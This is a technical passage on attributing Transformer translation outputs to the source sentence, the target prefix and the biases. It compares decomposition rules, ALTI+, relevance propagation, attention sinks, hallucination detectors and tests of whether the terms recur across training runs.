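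The same measure recovered grammatical links with a precision of 56%, compared with 29% for picking earlier words from the sentence at random. It did best on pairs such as an adjective and its noun, which also tend to occur together. For personal pronouns, the most important word by this measure referred to the same person or thing 27% of the time, compared with 37% for choosing the most recent pronoun. The model seems to rely mainly on familiar word pairs and repeated words, though these results come from one small model and English text.

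### Why the split is not unique

Oh and Schuler call their decomposition exact, and it is. But so is every other line through the same point on the activation curve. For any slope $a$,

$$\phi(u) = a\,u + \big(\phi(u) - a\,u\big)$$

Choosing $a = \phi'(u)$ gives the tangent, while $a = \phi(u)/u$ gives a line through the origin, which has no intercept. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) uses this second choice, the ratio, for networks that combine camera and radar data. It records every neuron's ratio in a normal run, then sets one sensor's input to zero in a second run and multiplies by the recorded ratios, which gives the other sensor's part. For ReLU, the ratio is 0 or 1, the same as the slope of the tangent, so the two methods agree.

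For swish they can disagree even about the sign. Suppose a neuron's input is −2, made up of −3 from the source and 1 from the prefix, with no bias. Its output is −0.24, and the following splits all add up to that:

| Rule | Source | Prefix | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent | 0.27 | −0.09 | −0.42 |
| Line through the origin | −0.36 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Slope of 1 | −3 | 1 | 1.76 |
| Softmax | −0.004 | −0.234 | 0 |

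Swish slopes slightly downwards at −2, so the tangent gives the source a positive part, whereas the line from the origin to the same point slopes upwards and gives it a negative part. The tangent better predicts the effect of a very small change in $u$, while the line through the origin avoids putting an unexplained remainder into $C$. The rule with a slope of 1 comes from a footnote by Mickus and colleagues, who suggest that for ReLU one could pass the input through unchanged and treat the rest as an offset.

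The softmax rule comes from *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). It computes what each part contributes to a neuron's input, puts these contributions through a softmax, and divides the neuron's output in the resulting proportions. The proportions are always positive, so each part's share has the same sign as the output. A part that adds nothing to the neuron's input still gets a share, because the softmax turns a zero into a positive number. The result also depends on whether we treat the German sentence as one part or as seven.

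In our example, the softmax rule gives the source 88% of the output of the second and fourth neurons and half of the output of the other two. The final terms become $S = (0.5, 0.57, -0.5, -0.57)$ and $T = (0.5, 0.43, -0.5, -0.43)$. Changing the rule lowers the source's share from 1 to 0.54 and raises the prefix's from 0 to 0.46, even though the model and the text are the same and both sums are exact.

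Hong and colleagues tested whether their method finds influential words. They gave Llama and Qwen language models questions together with misleading information, then hid the words that the method identified as contributing most to an internal signal of untruthfulness. On one set of factual prompts, the misleading text cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 61% to 3%, and hiding these words brought it back to 59%. An earlier method that chose words directly from the internal signal reached only 16%. Across six models and two datasets, the new method did better in ten of twelve comparisons, and both exceptions were Qwen models. So the softmax rule can find influential words, but the test doesn't show that its proportions are correct.

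### When the model is linear

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Local Interpretation of Transformer Based on Linear Decomposition*, proved that a Transformer with ReLU is a linear function of its input vectors and biases if the attention weights, the standard deviations and the set of active neurons are fixed. They found that only one decomposition of such a function assigns each input entirely to its own group and carries through addition and matrix multiplication. For a ReLU model, the tangents give this decomposition.

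They still weren't satisfied with the linear split's bias term, because it depends on the input. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives 3 from the source, −1 from the prefix and −1 from a bias, for a total of 1. The neuron is on, so the linear split assigns −1 to the bias. If the source had supplied nothing, the total would have been −2, the neuron would have been off, and the split would have assigned 0 to the bias.

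Their alternative gives the bias only what it would produce alone, which is $\max(0, -1) = 0$, and divides the remaining −1 between the texts. One version divides it in proportion to their signed contributions, which leaves 1.5 for the source and −0.5 for the prefix. Another uses absolute values, which leaves 2.25 and −1.25. The signed version has the advantage that a group's part equals the sum of its members' parts, but it becomes unstable when the contributions nearly cancel, so the researchers switched to absolute values in those cases.

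Both decompositions were tested on an English-German Transformer by deleting the four tokens each method ranked highest and measuring how much the probability of the model's output fell. The linear split scored 67.0 and the version with redistributed biases 68.0, compared with 30.4 for a random ranking. Ranking tokens by deleting each one separately scored 68.8, but took 21 seconds per example instead of 1.3. In two tests on classifying the sentiment of English reviews, redistributing the biases raised the score from 48.9 to 57.7 and from 81.6 to 87.1. Other methods reached at most 53.3 and 65.1.

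The small differences in translation suggest that several exact splits can rank tokens almost equally well. The test uses only the ranking, so we can't tell from it which split gives the right total for each text.

### Credit for choosing what to read

All the splits above treat the attention weights as fixed, so they don't credit the prefix for directing cross-attention to *gesehen*. They also don't credit the source when German material changes a later self-attention head's weights.

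Yang, Huang and colleagues estimated the size of this missing influence with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input. They first let the gradient pass only through the attention weights and standard deviations, and then only through the vectors they scale. In the translation model, the average gradient length was 2.26 for the first route and 15.05 for the second. The first route was negligible in the sentiment models, and they suspect that the decoder explains the difference.

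This supports fixing the weights as a first approximation. But a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and replacing a word in the prefix is a large one. The measurement also combines attention weights with standard deviations, so it doesn't isolate the queries.

A decomposition can instead assign part of the credit to the attention scores. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) traces relevance backwards through a translation model and approximates the softmax in attention by a first-order Taylor expansion, so some relevance passes to the queries and keys. The split then depends on this approximation.

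In 2026, Chen and colleagues introduced UNPACK, a method that gives the queries a fixed share of each attention head's credit. It starts from the score of the predicted word and traces it backwards through a language model. When credit reaches an attention head, UNPACK divides it among the positions the head attends to. It then gives a third of each position's credit to the components that built the query, a third to those that built the key, and a third to those that built the value. In a feed-forward sub-layer, it divides each neuron's credit according to what the components contributed to the neuron's input.

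The test used a task where queries are known to matter. GPT-2 Small reads a text that mentions Alice and Bob and then has Bob give a drink to someone, and it should write *Alice* next. Earlier experiments that altered the model's internal vectors had found heads that copy a name to the output, and other heads that steer them away from the repeated name by changing their queries. UNPACK found the steering heads among the inputs to the copying heads' queries in every case, with a median rank of 1, and among the inputs to their keys in 48% of cases, with a median rank of 10. The results list no rank for them among the inputs to the values, the only route that $S$, $T$ and $C$ follow. A decomposition with fixed weights would therefore miss what these heads do.

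Chen and colleagues also ranked the input tokens of 300 sentences by importance and set their embeddings to zero one after another, starting with either the most or the least important. If the ranking is good, the predicted word's probability falls much faster when the most important tokens are removed first. The area between the two probability curves was 0.085 for UNPACK and 0.084 for Information Flow Routes, an older method that doesn't take the predicted word into account. A random ranking scored about zero. Tracing queries and keys made little difference to this test, although it was essential for finding the steering heads.

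A component can get high credit without mattering for the task. Components in the bottom layer of GPT-2 got a lot of credit on every prompt, including matching control prompts in which no name was repeated. The heads that earlier experiments had identified appeared much less often on the controls. Chen and colleagues needed the controls to tell the two groups of components apart.

UNPACK is also less exact than a vector sum. It drops the biases and limits how much credit can grow when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, so the credits don't always add up to the original score. Without this limit, its token rankings were no better than chance in a test on 15 prompts.

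The equal thirds are also a convention, and the researchers used the same weights in all their tests. If we apply these weights to cross-attention in our one-layer example, the prefix gets a third of the credit for the cross-attention output, because the query comes from the prefix alone. The source's share of the final vector then falls from 1 to 0.67, and the prefix's rises from 0 to 0.33. Chen and colleagues tested only decoder-only models, so there is no evidence yet on whether a third is reasonable for the queries of a translation decoder.

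## How much of a translation comes from the source sentence

Much research on translation models uses a single percentage, the source contribution, instead of the vectors $S$ and $T$. This is the share of the influence on a prediction that a method assigns to the source sentence, with the rest assigned to the target prefix. Most published figures come from ALTI+, which tracks the influence of both texts forward from the input, or from relevance propagation, which traces it back from the predicted word.

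### How ALTI+ combines scores across layers

In 2022, Ferrando and colleagues extended ALTI from encoder-only models to translation models and called the result ALTI+. It works with vectors only inside a single attention sub-layer, including the residual connection and normalization around it. Between layers it works with numbers:

1. Write the output of each attention sub-layer as a sum of one vector per input position, plus biases. In self-attention, the residual vector counts towards the token's own position. In cross-attention it stays separate, because it holds what the decoder had before it read the German sentence in this layer.
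2. Turn every vector into a score with the ALTI distance formula. The scores at each position sum to 1, and the biases get none.
3. Put the scores of each encoder layer into a matrix, and multiply the matrices of all layers. Each entry of the product $C^{\text{enc}}$ gives the fraction of one encoder vector that comes from one German token, added up over every route between them.
4. Go up the decoder layer by layer, combining the cross-attention scores with the self-attention scores.

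For the last step, let $c_p^\ell$ be the row of scores that the encoder vectors get in the cross-attention of layer $\ell$ at position $p$. Let $\rho_p^\ell$ be the score of the residual vector there, and $a_{pq}^\ell$ the self-attention score of prefix position $q$. The contributions of the German tokens are then

$$R_p^\ell = c_p^\ell\, C^{\text{enc}} + \rho_p^\ell \sum_{q \le p} a_{pq}^\ell\, R_q^{\ell-1}, \qquad R_p^0 = 0$$

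The first part is what cross-attention adds in this layer. The second is German material already in the stream, including what self-attention copies from earlier positions. The source contribution is the sum of the entries of $R_p$ at the top layer.

Suppose the residual vector gets a score of 0.9 in every layer and at every position. The source contribution is then 10% after one layer, $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 19\%$ after two, and $1 - 0.9^6 = 47\%$ after six. It would reach 72% in a decoder with 12 such layers. The percentage therefore depends on depth as well as on how much each layer takes from the German sentence, so comparing models of different sizes is risky.

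Like ALTI, ALTI+ leaves out the feed-forward sub-layers and the normalization after them. In the one-layer example, it gives the source 100%, and would do so even if the feed-forward sub-layer's output were completely different. It also stops at the final vector, before the output matrix and the softmax, so it can't show whether the German sentence raised the score of *seen* relative to *eaten*. And because its scores are never negative, a contribution from the German sentence still counts towards the source even if a later layer cancels it.

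### Relevance propagation

In *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov adapted a method from image recognition. They take the score of the model's top-ranked word as the total relevance and pass it down the network. A conservation rule keeps the total constant from one layer to the next:

$$\sum_i R_i^{(\ell)} = \sum_j R_j^{(\ell+1)}$$

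The conservation rule doesn't determine how a neuron should divide its relevance among its inputs. Voita and colleagues give relevance only to inputs that raise the neuron's value, in proportion to how much they raise it. Ignoring biases, inputs that add 3, 1 and −2 get 75%, 25% and 0% of the relevance. Another version of the method treats positive and negative evidence as equally important and would give the same inputs 37.5%, 12.5% and 50%. Voita and colleagues rejected that version because its heatmaps did not look reasonable. Both versions conserve the total, so conservation alone doesn't show that the percentages are correct.

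In every decoder layer, some of the relevance passes into the encoder through cross-attention. At the bottom of the network, all of it is divided between source tokens and prefix tokens. Unlike ALTI+, the method propagates relevance through the output matrix and the feed-forward sub-layers, so its result is specific to one output word. It doesn't count the start marker as part of the prefix, so the first word of every translation has a source contribution of 100% by definition.

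### Sentence position, prefixes and training data

Voita and colleagues trained base-size Transformers on English-French data and averaged their results over 1,000 sentence pairs that all had the same source length and the same target length, for example 20 source tokens and 23 target tokens. They presented the results as curves and drew conclusions about trends.

The source contribution falls as the translation gets longer, and drops sharply at the end, when the model has to predict that the sentence is over. The researchers suggest that a longer prefix leaves less doubt about which source words to use, while fluency needs more attention. Part of the decline may occur simply because every new prefix token is another input that can take a positive share of the contribution.

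In a comparison of training sets of 1, 2.5, 5, 10, 20 and 30 million sentence pairs, models trained on more data generally relied more on the source and concentrated on fewer source tokens.

The balance did not shift steadily during training. With 1 million sentence pairs, training took about 57,000 batches:

- At first the source contribution fell, and the model concentrated on fewer tokens in both texts. Most of the change happened here.
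- Then both trends reversed. The source contribution rose and the model drew on more tokens.
- After about 20,000 batches the contributions were close to their final values. The source contribution turned once more, but little else changed.

With 20 million pairs, there was also a slow final stage in which the model again concentrated on fewer tokens.

The source contribution also depends on the prefix. It was higher when the model continued its own translation than when it continued a human reference, possibly because the model's translations are simpler. When the prefix came from an unrelated sentence, the source contribution dropped at every position, even with a prefix of one token, so the model did not recover by ignoring the prefix.

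Hallucinations are fluent translations that have little or nothing to do with the source. A long-standing explanation is that they result from a mismatch between training and use. During ordinary training, a model only continues correct prefixes, but in use it continues its own, including any mistakes. If this mismatch makes the model rely too much on the prefix, training that reduces it should raise the source contribution. Voita and colleagues tested two such methods. Minimum risk training has the model generate its own translations and rewards the better ones, and target-side word dropout replaces 10% of the prefix tokens with random ones. Both raised the source contribution, and the model from minimum risk training had the highest source contribution when given unrelated prefixes. Replacing source tokens instead of prefix tokens lowered the source contribution in that test. The results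 fit the explanation, but they measure reliance on the source, not how often the models hallucinate.

### What ALTI+ found in translation models

Ferrando and colleagues analysed two models, a six-layer German-English Transformer and the 418-million-parameter version of M2M-100. Averaged over 1,000 sentences, more than 47% of an encoder vector in M2M-100 came from the token at its own position, compared with 41% in the German-English model, even though M2M-100's encoder has 12 layers in which to mix tokens. In 2020, Brunner and colleagues used a different method on an encoder-only model and estimated about 10%, yet they could identify the original token from its vector 93% of the time. Such percentages depend on the method. But even at 41% or 47%, most of an encoder vector comes from context, so it would be wrong to credit *gesehen* alone with everything that cross-attention takes from its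 position.

To check the cross-attention scores, Ferrando and colleagues used 508 German-English sentence pairs in which people had linked the matching words. In the fifth decoder layer, the average alignment error rates over five training runs were:

| Method | Error rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 47.7 |
| Length of each source word's vector | 41.4 |
| The same, with residual connection and normalization | 42.5 |
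| ALTI+ scores | 38.8 |

The error rates varied by 0.8 to 1.7 points between runs, so the advantage over vector length is small but probably real. However, agreement with human links is only an indirect test. If the model produces a word because of the prefix, a faithful method should give the matching German word little credit, which would count as an error.

Ferrando and colleagues then induced hallucinations by adding an unknown-word token to the prefix. They counted a translation as hallucinated if it scored at least 20 BLEU without the extra token and at most 3 BLEU with it. The source contribution was much lower in the hallucinated translations. But the unusual prefix might lower the source contribution whether or not the model hallucinates.

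In M2M-100, the source contribution was also markedly lower for translation from English into Zulu and Xhosa than in the opposite direction. For English paired with French or Spanish, it followed a similar pattern in both directions. Zulu and Xhosa each have fewer than a million sentence pairs available for training, while French and Spanish each have more than 100 million. The researchers suggest that a prefix in a language the model has barely learned has the same effect as a disturbed prefix, but they say this needs more research. The lower contribution fits the finding that models with more training data rely more on the source. Another possible cause is that Zulu and Xhosa have long words, which a tokenizer may split into many pieces, and later pieces tend to depend on earlier ones.

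### The end-of-sentence token

A token can get a large attention weight and still add little, because the vector being weighted may be very short. Kobayashi and colleagues introduced the analysis of vector lengths in 2020 for this reason. In BERT, the separator token gets some of the largest weights, but its vectors tend to be shorter where its weights are larger, with a rank correlation of −0.69. For ordinary tokens, the correlation is −0.06. Common words also have shorter vectors than rare ones, though their weights are no smaller.

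The longest cross-attention vectors are a poor indicator of which German word the model is translating next. In the decoder layer where these vectors were longest, Kobayashi and colleagues found an alignment error rate of 25.0% for the word the decoder had just read, but 83.0% for the word it was about to write.

In translation models, the source's end-of-sentence token plays the role that the separator token plays in BERT. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that it receives a lot of cross-attention, although its value vectors are almost zero in every head. In four of five training runs of a German-English model, this token had that role, and in the fifth the final full stop did. The model seems to need some token that it can attend to without effect.

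The effect is easy to bound. For a head with weights $\alpha_j$ and value vectors $v_j$, *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a study of diffusion language models, uses the triangle inequality:

$$\Big\lVert \sum_j \alpha_j v_j \Big\rVert \le \sum_j \alpha_j \lVert v_j \rVert$$

If most of a head's attention weight is on tokens with very short value vectors, its output must be short. In the earlier example, *gesehen* had a score of 3, *Hund* 1 and the other five tokens 0. Suppose the end-of-sentence token, whose value vector is zero, scores 5 instead of 0. It takes 85% of the attention, the weight of *gesehen* falls from 0.72 to 0.11, and the head's output shrinks to 16% of its former length without changing direction. The weights still sum to 1, but the head adds much less information from the German sentence to the stream.

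Models appear to attend heavily to the end of the source sentence when the prefix already determines the next word. Ferrando and Costa-jussà added a little random noise to the embeddings of either the source sentence or the prefix and measured how much the probability of the next word varied. In one translation from German, *gentlemen* (after *ladies and*) and *by* (after *begin*) depended mainly on the prefix, and the model attended heavily to the end of the German sentence when predicting both. The name *Burtone* was split into three pieces, of which the first depended almost entirely on the source and the later two also depended on the pieces before them.

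Ferrando and colleagues later found that, in almost every layer, attention to the end-of-sentence token correlates strongly with the ALTI+ score of the residual vector in cross-attention. They take this as proof that the token lets the model skip the source. Some of that correlation follows from arithmetic, since attention to the token's near-zero vector leaves less weight for the German words and raises the residual's score. The noise experiment is better evidence because it measures dependence on the prefix without using attention.

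Voita and colleagues used relevance propagation and found instead that the end-of-sentence token contributed more to the translation than any other source token. They suggest that the model may use this token to judge the distance to the end or the tone of the whole sentence. Another possible reason is that their method also passes relevance through the attention weights. A token that reduces the weight on all the others affects the output even if it adds nothing itself, and ALTI+ does not count that effect.

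A value vector may also be important even when it is short. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) studies multimodal language models, where most positions attend strongly to the same few tokens. These tokens add nearly the same vector at every position, much like a bias. Turning the heads' outputs at other positions towards that vector improved performance, so the vector was not redundant in these models. It is an open question whether the same is true of translation decoders.

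The length of $s$ in the five-term sum also depends on which term includes the value bias. A value vector is $W_V e + b_V$, so if the end-of-sentence token's value vector is close to zero while the bias is not, $W_V e$ must be close to $-b_V$. The token then adds a sizeable vector to $s$, which the value bias in $c$ largely cancels. When $s$ is long, part of its length may come from this cancelled vector.

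### Attention in NLLB-200

Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, measured the cross-attention of NLLB-200's 600-million-parameter version on 1,000 English sentences, translated into four African languages. The percentages cover all layers, heads and decoding steps:

| Target language | Special tokens | Punctuation | Language tags | Words and word pieces |
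|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 78.1 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 16.5 |
| Kikuyu | 86.6 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 9.4 |
| Somali | 82.3 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 13.3 |
| Luo | 85.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 9.2 |

Mutisya and Mugane attribute the special tokens' percentages to the end-of-sentence token. For German, Turkish, Chinese and Hindi, words and word pieces got 17% to 20%. Other passages in the paper contradict the table, giving 30% to 35% for words and 40% to 45% for language tags.

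The study measured attention weights and not vectors, so it doesn't show that the model takes only a tenth or a sixth of its source information from actual words. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) had already found that, in the same version of NLLB-200, most heads of the last decoder layer put about 75% of their attention on the end-of-sentence token, whose encoder vector was about ten times shorter than those of other tokens.

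A rough calculation shows how much this corrects the table. The special tokens' average weight is 83%. If their value vectors are a tenth as long as the others, they account for 8.3 units of weighted length, against 16.8 for everything else, so their share falls to about a third. The real figure depends on the value matrices, which could shorten the special tokens' vectors further, as they do in the German-English models.

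Perhaps such a short vector gets so much attention because the other tokens have negative scores. With one token at 0 and six others at −3, the softmax gives the first token 77% of the attention.

Mutisya and Mugane recommend removing special tokens, tags and punctuation and rescaling the remaining weights so that they sum to 1. This helps show which English word the model attends to, but it removes the information needed to measure how much comes from the source. In the German example, filtering makes the head with 85% of its weight on the end-of-sentence token look identical to the head without it. *Gesehen* gets 78% in both, although one head's output is only 16% as long as the other's.

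They also argue that the token attracts attention because of its identity, not its position. The two are hard to separate in NLLB-200, since the token always comes at the end of the source. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) separated them in language models by replacing one token in a text with an end-of-sentence token at different positions. The inserted token became the strongest attractor in 88% to 95% of tests with ordinary attention, and in 71% to 99% with gated attention, which can scale down a head's output directly. In texts without such a token, the first position attracted the attention. Identity and position therefore both matter, at least in those models.

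### Detecting hallucinations

If hallucinations are translations detached from the source, a low source contribution should reveal them. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, using hallucinations that a model had produced without interference. They used 3,415 German-English translations that Guerreiro and colleagues had selected as suspicious. Annotators had labelled 323 of them as hallucinations and 1,044 as lesser errors. Their detector averages the ALTI+ source contribution over all output tokens in each translation.

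The table compares it with the model's log-probability for the translation and with four external tools. COMET-QE estimates quality without a reference, LASER and LaBSE compare the meanings of sentences across languages, and XNLI checks whether the source and translation imply each other. AUC is the probability, in percent, that a detector ranks a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random translation that isn't one. Guessing scores 50. Precision is the percentage of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the detector catches 90% of all hallucinations.

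| Detector | All: AUC | Fully detached: AUC | All: precision | Fully detached: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI+ | 84.9 | 98.7 | 12.5 | 67.4 |
| Log-probability | 83.0 | 93.5 | 13.9 | 31.0 |
| LaBSE | 91.7 | 98.5 | 25.9 | 70.3 |
| XNLI | 90.9 | 98.7 | 24.1 | 60.4 |
| LASER | 79.4 | 91.2 | 14.4 | 20.8 |
| COMET-QE | 70.2 | 66.1 | 14.2 | 6.0 |

In detecting translations entirely unrelated to the source, ALTI+ had twice the precision of log-probability and did about as well as the best external tools. Across all hallucinations it was no better than log-probability, probably because its score is averaged over the sentence, and a few invented words hardly change the average for a long sentence.

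Dale and colleagues also used ALTI+ to repair translations. For each of 200 source sentences, they generated alternative translations by randomly switching off parts of the network, and chose the one with the highest source contribution according to ALTI+. Annotators found hallucinations in 53% of the original translations and 22% of the replacements. When they chose replacements with COMET-QE instead, the rate was also 22%, and with LaBSE it was 16%. The proportion of correct translations rose from 20% to 49% with ALTI+ and to 56% with LaBSE.

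These results came from one model and one language pair, and they were not fully replicated in the 2023 benchmark by Dale and colleagues, which covers 18 translation directions of NLLB-200 with 144 to 197 annotated sentence pairs each. Log-probability correctly ranked 79% of pairs of translations by how badly they hallucinated, compared with 74% for ALTI+. The best detector on average was BLASER-QE, which uses multilingual sentence embeddings to predict how similar two sentences are in meaning. A detector based on unusual attention patterns got 53%, close to chance, and leaving out the end-of-sentence token did not help much.

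The order reversed when the researchers induced hallucinations by multiplying all cross-attention outputs by 0.3, with ALTI+ scoring 83% and log-probability 72%. This is expected, because shrinking cross-attention directly lowers the quantity that ALTI+ measures. Natural hallucinations may not arise that way, so a method's success on induced ones is weak evidence that it will work in practice. The same limitation applies to the earlier experiment with unknown-word tokens.

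ALTI+ did better on individual words, where it beat log-probability at detecting hallucinations, and combining the two worked better still. A reversed version, which measures how much the model used each source token, was best at detecting omissions in whole sentences, scoring 77% against 56% for log-probability. But word-level ALTI+ scores tend to be low at the ends of words, as with *Burtone*, even when nothing is wrong.

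A fixed threshold of source contribution is hard to justify as a test for hallucination. Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, translated about 473,000 English sentences into 164 languages with the 3.3-billion-parameter NLLB-200, looking for offensive words that were not in the English. They treated a word with a source contribution below 40% as much more likely to be a hallucination. But the mean over all words was 39.0%, so an average word would fall below the threshold. The mean for offensive words was 37.5%. This difference is too small to classify single words, though it was consistent, and among words that translate a description of a person, the medians differed significantly in 84% of the languages with toxic output.

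Individual words can differ much more. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), Meta's report on NLLB-200, gives a source contribution of 0.35 for *idiots* in a translation from Wolof, and 0.77 for *Nazis* in a translation where the word was correct. Typical levels also vary between studies. Dale and colleagues list correct English-Spanish translations from the smaller NLLB-200 model with average source contributions of 0.58 to 0.69, well above the mean in the toxicity study. The two studies use different models, languages and sentences, so a threshold from one is unlikely to suit the other.

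Since then, external detectors have become the usual choice. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) uses BLASER 2.0-QE to select the hallucinated translations that a language model is trained to avoid. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) still lists ALTI+ in its review of detectors, alongside work that describes BLASER-QE as the state of the art. ALTI+ needs no second model, which was an advantage for low-resource languages in the 2023 benchmark, where XNLI fell almost to chance, although BLASER-QE still performed well.

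Detectors trained for one language pair can do even better. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) describes one for Sinhala-English translation with an AUC of 97.2, compared with 88.2 for LaBSE and 88.0 for log-probability. Its performance fell to about chance when the source sentence was removed or replaced with another, so it does compare the translation with the source. However, it was trained on artificial errors, and the NLLB-200 results show that rankings on artificial hallucinations may not carry over to natural ones.

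## Whether the terms track translation quality and recur across training runs

Most of the source contributions in the previous section come from a single trained model. Training starts from random weights, so a second run with the same settings gives a different model, whose terms may differ in length and direction. In October 2023, Mickus and Vázquez tested whether they do, for both the five-term sub-layer-wise sum and the three-term token-wise sum.

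They expected a model's geometry, meaning the norm ratios and cosines of its terms, to depend on the training data but not on the random seed, which fixes the random choices during training. They expected it to differ between beam search and forced decoding, because only forced decoding shows the decoder the reference translation. They also expected it to change consistently with translation quality, since otherwise it couldn't explain why one model translates better than another.

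### Six models and one test set

Mickus and Vázquez used the Marian toolkit to train six models that translate into English, each with six encoder and six decoder layers. They trained on up to 5 million sentence pairs per language from the Tatoeba Challenge, a large multilingual collection.

| Source languages | Sentence pairs | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 5 million | 3, with different seeds |
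| Slavic | 33 million | 1 |
| Indo-European | 58 million | 1 |
| Multilingual | 76 million | 1 |

Each model trained for 72 hours on four GPUs and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The researchers computed both sums at these checkpoints on the same 19,425 Russian-English sentence pairs, none from the training data. The three models with several source languages share a seed with the first Russian model, so only the Russian models show the effect of changing the seed.

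All six models learned to translate Russian, because the larger training sets include it, but Russian makes up at most about 15% of the Slavic set and 7% of the multilingual one.

### Beam search and forced decoding

For every checkpoint, Mickus and Vázquez averaged each score over the test set twice, once with beam search and once with forced decoding. This gave 96 pairs of training curves, one for each combination of eight terms, two scores and six models. The rank correlation between the two curves was above 0.986 in every pair. The Pearson correlation, which also depends on the sizes of the changes, was below 0.99 in only seven pairs, six of which involved the input term $i$. The lowest Pearson correlation was 0.901, for the cosine of $i$ in one of the Russian models.

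They conclude that the decompositions are invariant to the decoding method, but the correlations don't establish this, because a constant gap between two curves doesn't lower their correlation. For example, if beam search gave norm ratios of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 at three checkpoints and forced decoding gave 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the correlation would be exactly 1. Such a gap is plausible, since Voita and colleagues found a higher source contribution when a model continued its own translation than when it continued a human reference.

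The two curves also share a training trend. A model can barely translate after 1,000 steps, and its terms change a lot from there, whichever way the decoder runs. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) suggests how much correlation such a trend can produce. Trott measured how strongly attention heads in Pythia language models attend to the preceding token at 16 points in training, and took the strongest head of each model. The training curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between different seeds of the same architecture. The average was still 0.95 between architectures, although the largest has about 30 times as many parameters as the smallest.

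So forced decoding seems good enough for tracking how the average terms change during training. We can't tell from the experiment whether the two methods give the same average at a given checkpoint, or similar terms for a given sentence.

### Quality over the whole test set

To relate geometry to quality, Mickus and Vázquez sampled pairs of checkpoints. For each pair, they took the difference in a term's average score and the difference in BLEU. They then computed the rank correlation between the two sets of differences, ignoring its sign because they only wanted to know whether quality and geometry change together.

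The correlations tended to be high, but they varied a lot between models. For the cosine of the bias term $c$, the correlation was 0.095 in one Russian model and 0.413 in another that differed only in its seed. Measuring quality with COMET or with chrF++, a metric based mainly on short character sequences, gave similar results overall but changed some correlations by about 0.1.

Which models show the connection also depends on the decomposition. For the cosine of the self-attention term $t$, the correlation with BLEU was surprisingly low in the Indo-European model and second highest in the first Russian model. For the prefix term $T$, the correlation was second highest in the Indo-European model and well below all the others in the first Russian model. These results don't contradict each other, because $t$ and $T$ are different quantities, but a researcher who computed only one of them would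 have drawn a different conclusion about the same model depending on which one they chose.

Correlating differences between checkpoints doesn't remove the training trend. Suppose BLEU and the norm ratio of some term both rise linearly during training, for unrelated reasons. For any two checkpoints, the differences in BLEU and in the norm ratio are both proportional to the number of training steps separating the checkpoints, so the correlation between these differences is exactly 1. One could separate quality from training time by comparing different runs after the same number of steps, or by subtracting the average training curve first. Mickus and Vázquez did neither, though they call the difference in geometry between good and bad models "mostly trivial".

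The variation between seeds is harder to attribute to the trend, because the three Russian models had the same data, settings and training time. It may be larger than it appears, because the correlations are reported without their signs. If the cosine of $c$ rose with BLEU in one run and fell with it in another, both could still be reported as 0.4. The signs are also needed to learn what the terms of a good translation model look like.

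### Quality of single sentences

An explanation of a translation usually concerns one sentence, so Mickus and Vázquez repeated the test on 3,000 sentences separately. For each sentence, they picked two checkpoints of a model at random and compared the change in COMET with the change in each term's score. The correlations were often much lower than for the whole test set, and the researchers think many are spurious, judging by their p-values. With 3,000 sentences, a correlation of about 0.036 is significant at the 5% level, so the correlations that were not significant were practically zero.

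Some combinations still worked fairly well. In the token-wise sum, norm ratios followed COMET better than cosines did. The three Russian models again differed from each other about as much as models trained on different data did.

We should expect lower correlations for single sentences even if quality and geometry are related in the same way for every sentence. Suppose that training moves both scores by a common amount with a standard deviation of 1, and that each sentence adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 3 to each score. The correlation for single sentences is then $1/(1+9) = 0.1$. Averaging over 19,425 sentences shrinks the noise to about 0.02 and raises the correlation to almost 1. The terms may therefore still be related to what the model does with a sentence, but the drop means that we can't take a change in a norm ratio as a sign that a particular translation has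 improved.

A second version compared two different sentences at two random checkpoints. The correlations were often higher, perhaps because sentences differ in length and difficulty, which can affect both COMET and the terms. The first Russian model and the multilingual model had very high correlations for almost every term, while many correlations in the other models were not significant. The difference among the Russian models is one of the clearer signs of variation between runs, because all three were trained on the same data.

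### Comparing training curves

The last test asks directly whether models with the same training data develop in the same way. One run may simply learn faster than another, so Mickus and Vázquez compared the training curves with dynamic time warping, a method that stretches or compresses the time axis to find the best match. For curves $a$ and $b$, it fills in a table of costs:

$$D(m,n) = |a_m - b_n| + \min\{D(m-1,n),\; D(m,n-1),\; D(m-1,n-1)\}$$

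The last entry is the distance between the curves. For example, the curves (0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6) have a distance of zero, because they go through the same values at different speeds.

Six models form 15 pairs, and three of these are pairs of Russian models. If only the training data mattered, the three Russian distances should be small. A permutation test checks this by asking how often three distances drawn at random from the 15 would be at least as small in total. In the token-wise sum, the p-values were:

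| Score | Source $S$ | Prefix $T$ | Biases $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.503 | 0.316 | 0.380 |
| Norm ratio | 0.222 | 0.422 | 0.231 |

For the cosine of $S$, about half of all random choices gave distances as small as the Russian ones. None of the six p-values is close to the usual threshold of 0.05. The second and third Russian models in particular often had very different curves.

Eight of the ten comparisons using the sub-layer-wise sum were significant, while none of the other six were. For the norm ratio of the cross-attention term $s$, the p-value was 0.002. This is the lowest value possible, since there are 455 ways to choose three pairs from 15, and it means the three Russian pairs were the closest of all. For the cosine of the same term, the p-value was 0.367.

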